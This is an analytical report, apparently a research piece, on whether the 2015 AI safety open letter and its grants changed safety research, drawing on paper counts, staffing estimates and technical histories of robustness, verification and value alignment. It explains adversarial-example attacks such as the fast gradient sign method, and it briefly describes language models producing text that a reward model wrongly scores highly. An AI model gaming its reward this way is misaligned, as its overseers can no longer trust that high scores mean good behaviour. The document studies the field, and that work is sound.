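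*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) instead ran a single search for safety phrases on arXiv, counting each paper once. It found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. An earlier attempt used a separate search for each topic, but this counted some papers several times and included many ordinary machine learning papers. Removing the word "interpretability" alone cut that topic's count severalfold, because the word had matched so much unrelated work.

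There is no single correct figure for safety's share of AI research, so growth within one dataset is more informative than a comparison between datasets, as long as the dataset's definition of safety research stayed fixed.

### The missing baseline

Testing the letter's effect on safety's share of AI research would require a series that uses one definition of safety from about 2010 to 2026, and none seems to exist. Azmi and colleagues come closest, with one search covering the whole period up to June 2025, but they report only counts, not shares. The arXiv search starts in 2015, ETO's safety data in 2017 and the conference project's data in 2019, so none of them covers the years before the letter.

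Combining sources doesn't solve the problem either. The Scopus counts could be divided by the total number of AI publications, but the totals in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which also come from Georgetown, cover only 2016 to 2024, with no year before the letter. They are also based on a collection other than Scopus.

The gap looks fairly easy to fill. The conference project's code and prompts are public, and ICML and NeurIPS were already well established in 2010. Anyone could run the same classification on the two conferences' papers from 2010 to 2018, which would cover five years before the letter and four after it. That is enough time to see whether the trend changed in 2016 or 2017, but the early numbers might be too small to show a modest effect. An increase from two safety papers at a conference in 2014 to four in 2017 could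 easily be chance.

### What the shape of the curve implies

Three datasets have yearly counts for the early 2020s, and they agree well on timing. The table gives each year's count as a multiple of the previous year's.

| Year | Scopus search | arXiv search | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 2023 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| 2024 | 2.30 | 2.46 | 3.66 |
| 2025 | – | 1.74 | 2.01 |

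Growth was modest in 2022. The number of papers roughly doubled in 2023 and grew even faster in 2024. The three searches use different definitions and collections, so a quirk in one of them is unlikely to have produced this pattern. The pattern also fits the jump that ETO found in 2023.

Safety's share of papers at the conferences rose by about 8 percentage points between 2019 and 2026, and more than 90% of that rise came after 2022. Most papers accepted in 2023 and later were probably written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release is a strong alternative to the letter as an explanation for the rise.

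The early figures also put an upper limit on the letter's direct effect. Papers prompted by the letter or the grants should have appeared mainly from 2016 to 2019. In 2019, nine of the 2,701 papers at the three conferences were about safety. Even if all nine existed only because of the letter, they would be 0.3% of that year's papers. This limit applies only to the project's narrow definition of safety, which probably excludes much of the work on reliable and verifiable systems that the priorities paper asked for. The possible effect is larger under ETO's definition, by which safety was already around 2% of AI research.

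Still, a curve that stays low for years and then climbs steeply could have an early cause, because anything that grows by a constant percentage looks like this. If the conference share had grown at a steady 58% a year, the rate that leads from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, it would have been 1.3% in 2022 and 3.3% in 2024. The real figures were not very different, at 1.0% and 4.2%. If the letter drew a few dozen people into safety research in 2015, and they then trained students and recruited colleagues, it could in principle have produced such a curve.

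The counts fit steady growth less well than the share does. If growth were steady, the counts would rise at about the same rate each year, but the Scopus count fell slightly in 2022 and then doubled. The arXiv count's annual growth rose from 22% to 146% within two years. Something new seems to have started around 2023. The letter may have helped indirectly, if its early recruits had methods and students ready when interest surged, but this can't be tested with totals for the whole field.

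### How many people work on safety?

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of effort because some organisations publish much more than others. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) instead listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
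| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Technical staff doubled in three years, while safety papers rose from 48 to 744 at the conferences and from 427 to 3,813 in the arXiv search. Dedicated staff may have become more productive, but probably not by enough to explain this increase. More likely, most of the new papers came from people outside these organisations. The conference data support this, since five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026.

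A researcher who commented on the estimates argued that they greatly undercount the field because many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that this was a limitation. Smaller errors inflate the estimates. For example, the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

Of the 70 technical entries in the list, five were founded before the letter, none in 2015, five in 2016 and three from 2017 to 2019. The other 57 were founded in 2020 or later.

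The five groups that started in 2016 are the only sign of a response soon after the letter. They include OpenAI, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a group led by Owain Evans. Russell and Evans had both won 2015 grants, so a link to the grant programme is plausible. But both were working on the subject before they received the money, and five new groups in one year could be a coincidence. The list may also miss groups that started early and then closed or changed direction, which would make it undercount new groups in the years around 2015.

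McAleese also drew a curve of staff numbers from 2010 to 2025, which rises slowly until about 2020 and then quickly. The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list has only one staff figure for each organisation and the curve seems to apply it to every year since the organisation was founded. Under that method, all 30 safety researchers now listed for Google DeepMind would be counted from 2010.

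### What researchers think of safety

Surveys of AI researchers show growing support for safety research. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, 69% of respondents thought society should prioritize it more or much more than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. The next survey, in 2023, again found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority.

These surveys can't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because the first wave, in 2016, came after it. People who care about AI risk may also have been more likely to reply. One commenter on the 2022 results pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo on the survey and argued that there was no good way to measure the bias it might have caused. The wording also makes the trend harder to interpret, because respondents compared the right level of priority with the current level, which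 was rising. Someone who wanted the same amount of safety research in both years might have answered "more" in 2016 and "about the same" in 2022. If many people did so, the increase from 49% to 69% understates how far opinion moved.

For *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety research by importance and by how likely work on them was to succeed. They favoured early warning and monitoring of risks, including tests for dangerous abilities. These ratings may help funders choose between projects, but they are weak evidence of how many researchers in the wider field would work on those projects.

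Supporting a topic also takes much less effort than working on it. In 2022, 69% of the surveyed researchers wanted more priority for safety, but it was the subject of 1.0% of the papers at the three conferences. Many respondents may have sincerely wanted more safety research and expected somebody else to do it. The same could be true of the people who signed the letter.

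## Did work on robustness, verification and value alignment change course around 2015?

We can learn little about the letter's effect from the total number of safety papers, because it rose too late. Individual topics are more informative. If the letter changed what researchers studied, the topics listed in the priorities paper should have grown faster than other topics after 2015.

Work in these three areas mostly did not change course around 2015. Research on adversarial examples, which the priorities paper never mentions, was already growing before the letter and became one of the largest topics in safety. The paper did list verification, but that field's growth owes more to adversarial examples, which gave researchers something new to prove. The strongest case for the letter's influence is value alignment, which was an obscure topic before 2015. Some of the people who developed its main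 method gave safety as their reason, but most of the papers came after 2022, when the method had turned out to make language models more useful.

### Robustness

People were designing inputs to fool learning systems about ten years before the letter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the text inside images. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Biggio and Roli complain that newcomers wrongly date the field from 2014, when the research extended to deep learning.

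Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f choose l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Every pixel of the altered image, x + r, also had to stay within its normal range. The exact answer is usually too hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it with a standard optimisation method. The method worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. AlexNet, a well-known network, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although the changes were barely visible.

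A network still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time when random noise made them hard to read, but much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or different training data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper, signed the letter about a year later.

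Finding examples this way was slow. In December 2014, the month before the letter, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster way, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights.
- J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is.
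- ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of making each pixel slightly brighter.
- The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, +1 or −1.
- ε is the size of the change, the same for every pixel, and η is the resulting pattern to add to the image.

Every pixel changes by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, a routine part of training.

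Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 1,000 inputs, with weights of average size 0.1. If every input changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 1. With more inputs of the same average weight, the sum would rise proportionally more. Random noise does far less damage because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

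The fast method made a defence called adversarial training practical. The network learns from both ordinary images and freshly altered ones, all correctly labelled. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

A network trained against one-step attacks may still fail against an attacker who takes many steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore wrote the whole contest as one problem:

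min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, and the attacker picks the change δ that makes it as large as possible. The designer then picks weights θ that keep this worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues approximated the attacker's choice by taking repeated small gradient steps, moving the image back into the allowed range whenever a step took it outside. Their network classified 46% of images correctly under this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

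The 2017 paper "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives security as the reason for the work, with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples. Its mathematics came from robust optimisation, which the paper traces back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Both the security concerns and the mathematics would have been available without the letter.

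Progress since then has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record from 71% to 74%. They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off near 90%, about what people scored on the altered images in a small test. Even with unlimited data, matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score would not be desirable.

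*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the main leaderboard scores 75.28% under attack. It scores 93.6% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so its designers gave up about six points of accuracy on those images to make it robust. The newest entries for this test date from 2024, probably because many researchers have moved on to language models. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against language models, argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that progress was slow even on the old ones.

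The number of papers grew far faster than the accuracy. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 on arXiv in the two years before their review. Carlini (2018), a reading list last updated in November 2019, links to a catalogue of more than 1,000. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, that catalogue held 13,697 papers when it stopped updating in September 2025. The Waseda group has continued it with an automatic classifier, which had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. The classifier also includes papers on related subjects such as poisoned training data, so recent growth may be somewhat exaggerated.

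Research on AI security did start growing quickly around 2015. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews into attacks on AI systems and defences. Both kinds were rare until about 2015 and then multiplied, with attacks pulling ahead from 2016. Reviews cite selectively and probably omit many minor early papers, which would make the growth look more sudden than it was.

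Even without the letter, we would expect this curve to rise from 2015 or 2016 because of two earlier papers. The discovery that set off the growth came in December 2013, and the method that made experiments quick to run came a year later. The priorities paper also discusses security at length without mentioning the problem, so the letter is unlikely to have caused a boom in work on it, though it may have made the general subject of robustness more respectable.

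According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning*, the yearly number of articles on the topic rose by 105% in China and fell by 9% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. The total number of American AI articles rose by 35% over the same years, so the topic's share of American AI research fell by about a third (0.91 / 1.35 = 0.67).

### Verification

Russell and colleagues acknowledged earlier work on verifying neural networks, citing two books from 2006 and 2010 and a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, but added that much remained to be done. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the smooth response curve of each unit with a coarse approximation that was easier to reason about. If the approximation appeared to violate a safety property, they checked whether the real network did too, and refined the approximation if it didn't. Methods of this kind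 could handle networks with perhaps 10 or 20 hidden units.

The big step came in 2017 with Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford described in *Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It works on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). The rest of the network only multiplies and adds. A classic procedure called the simplex method easily solves even large systems of linear equations and inequalities, so the difficulty lies entirely in the ReLUs.

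A made-up network with two hidden units can show how the proof works. The input x lies between −1 and 1. The hidden units are a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. We want to prove that y is always below 1.1.

1. The solver assumes the opposite, that some allowed input gives y ≥ 1.1, and looks for it.
2. It first ignores the ReLU rules and satisfies only the linear constraints. One solution is x = 0, a = 1.1, b = 0, y = 1.1.
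3. It then checks the ReLU rules. Since x = 0, a should be 0, so the solver corrects a. Now y is too small, and it has to adjust b, which breaks the rule for b.
4. After a few failed repairs of the same unit, the solver splits the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.
5. Neither case allows y ≥ 1.1, so no such input exists and the property holds. If one of the cases had produced a solution, it would have been a concrete input on which the network fails.

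Splitting all of 300 units would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex repairs first and splits only when it has to, so it can often settle a question after examining a tiny fraction of those cases, though this isn't guaranteed. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The networks replaced a table of manoeuvres that was too big for the onboard hardware. One property checked was that the network never classifies the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved several such properties and found inputs that violated others.

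Later tools handle much larger networks. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between them, still included the aircraft networks in 2025, but the largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and more than 13 million ReLUs. The VGG-16 problems cover only very small changes to particular images. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

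One way to verify bigger networks is to accept a statistical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed randomised smoothing in 2019. A computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can alter it. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size matters much less. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against changes up to a modest limit for 49% of the images they tested from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

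In both the VGG-16 problems and randomised smoothing, the property to prove is that no small change to an image changes its label, which means the image has no adversarial examples nearby. Before 2013, people verifying a neural network had to find a specification for each application, and for most networks nobody could write one. Adversarial examples led to a simple specification that fits nearly any classifier. By 2018, it was natural for *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* to cover verification and adversarial attacks together.

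In the priorities paper, Russell and colleagues hoped to verify an agent's modules separately, such as those that predict, estimate the state of the world and choose actions, and then combine the guarantees to cover the whole agent. For the long term, they wanted proofs about systems that rewrite themselves. Most later research instead examined how single trained networks respond to small changes in their inputs.

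There is no good count of verification papers over time. Juric and colleagues accepted a search only if at least 90% of its results were relevant, and they dropped verifiability because the word is too common in ordinary software research for any search they tried to meet that standard. So existing data can't show whether verification outgrew comparable topics that weren't on the letter's list, which would be the strongest test of the letter's effect. The main technical advance in verification came in 2017 from an aviation problem, and the topic most closely tied to it, adversarial examples, became very large without being on the list.

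### Value alignment

The oldest method here is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward for each situation and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by starting with someone's behaviour and working out what reward that person seems to be pursuing.

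If the person acts optimally, the reward must make each action they take at least as good as every alternative. In symbols, for every state s and every action a,

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

where a* is the action the person chose and Q is the total future reward from taking an action and behaving like that person afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for less.

The inequalities do not determine a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the chosen action beats the next best one by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards to keep the answer simple. In small problems, such rewards can be found by linear programming, which also handles the easy part of Reluplex.

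Ng and Russell had two reasons for wanting a method that infers goals from behavior, known as inverse reinforcement learning. One was to model how people and animals behave, for instance what a foraging bee is trading off. The other was to teach machines tasks such as driving, because it is hard to write down what counts as driving well but easy to watch a good driver. Neither reason came from a fear of advanced AI. By 2010 Ng's group at Stanford had used related methods to teach a model helicopter aerobatics from an expert's flights. Researchers working on value alignment therefore started with a working technique and an active literature. Around 2015 they began to argue that the same technique might keep very capable systems in line with what people want. Russell's group soon developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version in which the person and the machine work together.

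Watching people has an obvious limit, because the person must be able to do the task. Judging is often easier than doing. Few people can do a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their method repeats three steps:

1. A program acts, at first at random, and a person watches pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one of each pair.
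2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The program trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward model turns its scores into a probability with a formula that statisticians have long used to rank chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A. If the two clips score the same, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more and to 95% if A scores three points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made.

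A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. In Atari games and simulated robotics, the program needed human judgements on less than 1% of its experience.

This idea also predated 2015. Russell and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on learning preferences, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their approach closely followed work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The main contribution of Christiano's group was to make the approach work with deep networks on far more complicated tasks.

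*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) explicitly connected the difficulty of writing down a goal with worries that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from ours. For those worries it cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Of the three lines of work, value alignment has the strongest link to the people and ideas behind the letter. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 grants, and his co-author Shane Legg had signed the letter as a founder of DeepMind.

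However, these people might well have done the work anyway. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which set out the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, came out in the summer of 2014, half a year before the letter. The letter may have helped them find colleagues and persuade their companies to listen, but they clearly knew about the problem already.

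The method then spread to language models. These learn to predict the next word of existing text, which is not the same as giving a helpful answer. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, the language model trained to score highly, which roughly means making this quantity as large as possible:

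average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the original model)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model from producing strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Such text would be a small-scale example of the reward manipulation that Russell and colleagues had warned about.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues still described the problem as alignment. But a method that lets a small model beat one more than a hundred times its size is attractive to any company that sells language models, whatever its views on safety. OpenAI used a very similar procedure for ChatGPT later that year.

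The growth in papers fits this history. Juric and colleagues, whose data end in 2019, described value alignment's "sudden growth from relative obscurity" but still classed it as a low-volume topic. Some of that early growth may reflect only the new name. Most of the growth came later. The project that classified papers at three leading machine learning conferences counted 457 on alignment training between 2019 and 2026. It found only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, so at least 343 of the 457, or three quarters, must be from 2023 or later.

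The pace of work changed twice. The first change, around 2016 or 2017, was small, and its timing, topic and stated motive are consistent with the letter having influenced it. The second was many times larger and followed the commercial success of language models.

### The 2015 list and the research of the 2020s

The same conference project sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subtopics. The last column shows roughly how these match the priorities paper.

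| Subtopic | Papers, 2019–2026 | In the 2015 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | No |
| Alignment training | 457 | Yes, under validity |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Only as security in general |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | 286 | Only as security in general |
| Safeguards | 199 | Partly, under security |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard to check) | 164 | Partly, under control |
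| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | No |
| Monitoring | 53 | Yes, as anomaly detection |
| Safety with several AI systems | 45 | Partly |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Not by name |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Yes, at length |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Yes |
| Control | 9 | Yes, as containment |
| Four others combined | 18 | Mixed |

The last row combines strategy and forecasting (8 papers), biological risk (3), AI welfare (2) and model organisms (5), which are models that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait.

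Of the 2015 priorities, alignment training is the clear success and agent foundations is the clearest disappointment. Russell and colleagues gave a long paragraph and about a dozen references to the foundations of reasoning and decision-making, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, but the conferences accepted only 27 papers on such questions in eight years. They accepted even fewer on containment, just nine. These counts may understate both topics, since much of the work appears outside the main conferences. Verification has no subtopic of its own, so its papers are counted either under adversarial robustness or outside the safety class.

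Interpretability is the largest topic, but the body of the priorities paper never mentions it. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) includes five papers on explainable AI from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady increase from 2016 and a jump in 2018. Juric and colleagues also found that interpretability contributed more than any other topic to the growth of safety research up to 2019. So a topic that wasn't on the list began growing steadily in 2016, when we would expect the letter to start having an effect. Whatever caused that growth could also have increased work on the listed topics. As with value alignment, part of the rise may come from new vocabulary, because few authors used the term "explainable AI" before 2016.

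The trend in interpretability afterwards differs between datasets. In the conference data, it overtook adversarial robustness as the largest subtopic in 2023. *Whose Safety?*, which draws on a different set of papers, reports that interpretability and related work lost share between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability is a large part of the field in both datasets.

Work on the social half of the 2015 list didn't change course around 2015 either. Juric and colleagues found that the number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and rapidly since 2010, while there were hardly any on AI policy until 2018. The rapid growth in ethics papers began five years before the letter, so the letter can't have started it. Policy research could possibly have taken three years to respond to the letter, but by then governments had plenty of other reasons to take an interest in AI.

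Russell and colleagues anticipated several topics that look new. They suggested experiments on simple systems that try to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, which is close to what researchers now do with model organisms. They also wrote of defending against attacks from "within" a system, the central idea of today's research on control. These suggestions were good predictions, but almost nobody took them up for years, so it is hard to credit the paper with the later work.

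### The Singapore Consensus

A second list, written ten years later, shows how the field's own view of its priorities changed. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out the following month. Russell and Tegmark helped to write it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2015 letter. It covers research in three areas:

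- Assessment: measuring the risks of a system, including tests for dangerous capabilities and for the potential to escape human control.
- Development: specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- Control: monitoring a system once people are using it, and intervening if it misbehaves.

The second and third areas would have been familiar in 2015. Specification corresponds to validity, while verification and control keep their names, and control keeps most of its meaning. The first area is mostly new. In 2015 no general-purpose system had dangerous abilities that needed measuring, and the priorities paper says little about testing except that secure test-beds would be desirable. The Singapore list also concentrates on technical research into general-purpose AI, whereas the 2015 paper began with jobs, wages and the liability of car makers.

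The continuity could mean that the 2015 paper shaped how people think about safety, but some of the same people wrote both documents, and specification, verification and monitoring are standard steps in engineering any dangerous machine. The most telling example is verification, which was prominent in both lists, ten years apart, but in 2026 was still too small a topic at the main conferences for the people classifying safety papers to give it its own heading.

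## What did the 2015 grants produce, and would it have been done anyway?

The 2015 grants mostly paid people to continue research they had already begun. The winners reported 43 publications in the first year or so, about two thirds of which extend their earlier work. Some of that work was already about safety, and the money may have helped it grow. The Future of Life Institute had hoped, among other things, that researchers would take up new topics, but the early papers show few doing so.

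### The 43 publications

The Future of Life Institute posted its list of papers in 2016, about a year after the earliest projects began. *Making a Difference*, the institute's annual report for that year, matches almost every paper to a grant. By those matches, only 18 of the 37 grants had produced anything on the list, and one grant, to Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had produced six papers. The 19 grants with nothing on the list had not necessarily failed, because academic papers often take more than a year to appear and some grant winners published only online.

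The table below sorts the 43 entries into new and continuing work, based on how each title and the institute's note on it compare with the grantee's work before 2015. A paper counts as new if it takes up a topic from the priorities paper that the grantee had not worked on before, and as continuing if it extends the grantee's earlier research. These are judgement calls, and another reader might classify several papers differently.

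| Reading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | 6 | Conitzer on moral decisions by machines; Boddington on codes of ethics for AI |
| Continues earlier research | 29 | Ermon on probabilistic inference; Fallenstein's colleagues on agent foundations |
| Unclear | 8 | Russell on value alignment; Liang on detecting failures; Veloso on robots that describe their journeys |

All six papers on new topics are about ethics, and none is about verification, security or control. Vincent Conitzer of Duke, an expert on game theory and voting, worked with philosophers and psychologists on how a machine might learn to make moral judgements. Francesca Rossi, then at Padua, had spent years studying how computers represent preferences, and asked whether the same methods could represent moral principles. Paula Boddington, who had written about the ethics of genetic research, joined an Oxford project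 that aimed to adapt medicine's codes of ethics to AI.

Twelve of the 29 continuing papers are safety papers by almost any definition, but they came from people who already studied the risks of advanced AI: Fallenstein's colleagues, Nick Bostrom's group, Owain Evans and Roman Yampolskiy. Most of the others are ordinary computer science with a plausible link to safety. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for example, published four papers on estimating probabilities in very large models, a problem he had worked on since at least 2013. Better estimates might make a self-driving car safer, but they would also help with many other things.

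In the unclear cases, the grantee usually asked a new question about a subject they had already studied. Michael Wellman of Michigan had long studied automated trading, and his paper with Uday Rajan is about the ethics of trading programs.

One entry, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, can't be a result of the grants because it is a Reykjavik University technical report from 2013, before the letter. Bas Steunebrink, a co-author, won a 2015 grant to develop the same approach, so he may have listed the report as background. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that nobody checked whether the grants had paid for each item. Grantees have an incentive to report anything related to their project, so self-reported lists tend to overstate what a grant caused.

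The dates of four other technical papers raise a milder version of the same problem. The papers appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2016, but submissions had closed in September 2015. The earliest grant projects could start only on 1 September, so the grants could have paid for very little of that research.

Later accounts also made the total sound more impressive. The annual report omits the 2013 document but still gives the total as 43. It describes all 43 papers as peer-reviewed, although eight of the entries on the institute's website list no journal, conference or workshop. Open Philanthropy then quoted the figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers in its review of the programme.

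A grantee's career is better evidence than a list because it shows what the person did before and after the grant. Three of the technical grants are documented well enough to follow.

### Russell and value alignment

Stuart Russell's grant led to probably the best-known paper on the list. In his proposal, he promised a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of working out what someone wants from how they behave. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) appeared at NIPS, with Russell as the senior author.

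They saw two problems with having a robot learn only by watching people. First, the robot might adopt a person's goals as its own. A robot that observes someone wanting coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to want it itself. Second, a person doing a task efficiently is often a poor teacher. Someone showing a new colleague the coffee machine would point out where the spare beans are, even though this makes the coffee take longer.

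Their solution is a game between a human and a robot:

1. The game begins in some state s of the world, with a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't.
2. At each step both players see the state and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to a new state.
4. Both try to make the total reward as large as possible, counting later rewards for less.

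Because the robot's reward depends on θ, the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. Nobody has to program in teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes the human always picks whatever is best at that moment.

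| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are the better choice in the first round, but they mislead the robot into thinking that the human strongly prefers staples. By giving up 0.02 at the start, the human gains 4.10 later. When θ is below one half, making one of each is the better choice if

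1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ)

which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone who thought only about the first round would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The general result is that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it to a robot. Most earlier methods assumed that people demonstrate tasks perfectly. In a simulation, a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then collected reward on its own. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. A program played the human's part, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would teach.

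Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game can be rewritten as a decision problem for one player, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information generally are, though it can still be very hard.

Russell's case is a poor test of whether the grants changed what researchers studied. He had helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning in the late 1990s, and he co-wrote the priorities paper that recommends it, so the institute was paying him to do work he had already recommended. His proposal contains the central idea of the resulting paper, so he must have had it before he received the money. That paper also acknowledges five other sources of support, including the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, so something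 like it would probably have appeared anyway.

The grant is more likely to have influenced Russell's co-authors than Russell himself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student who had worked mainly on planning for robots, and he now leads a group on alignment at MIT. Anca Dragan had studied how robots can move so that people understand what they are about to do, and she later led safety research at Google DeepMind. Both might have followed Russell into the subject without the grant, but its money for students and joint projects plausibly explains why they did so at that time.

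Russell has kept working on the topic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), another paper from his group, presented a faster way to solve the game and dropped the assumption that the human is fully rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the human still acted to teach the robot, and the robot still interpreted those actions as teaching. Russell published a book on the same idea, *Human Compatible*, in 2019, and was still helping to write research priorities for the field in 2025.

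### Dietterich and unknown unknowns

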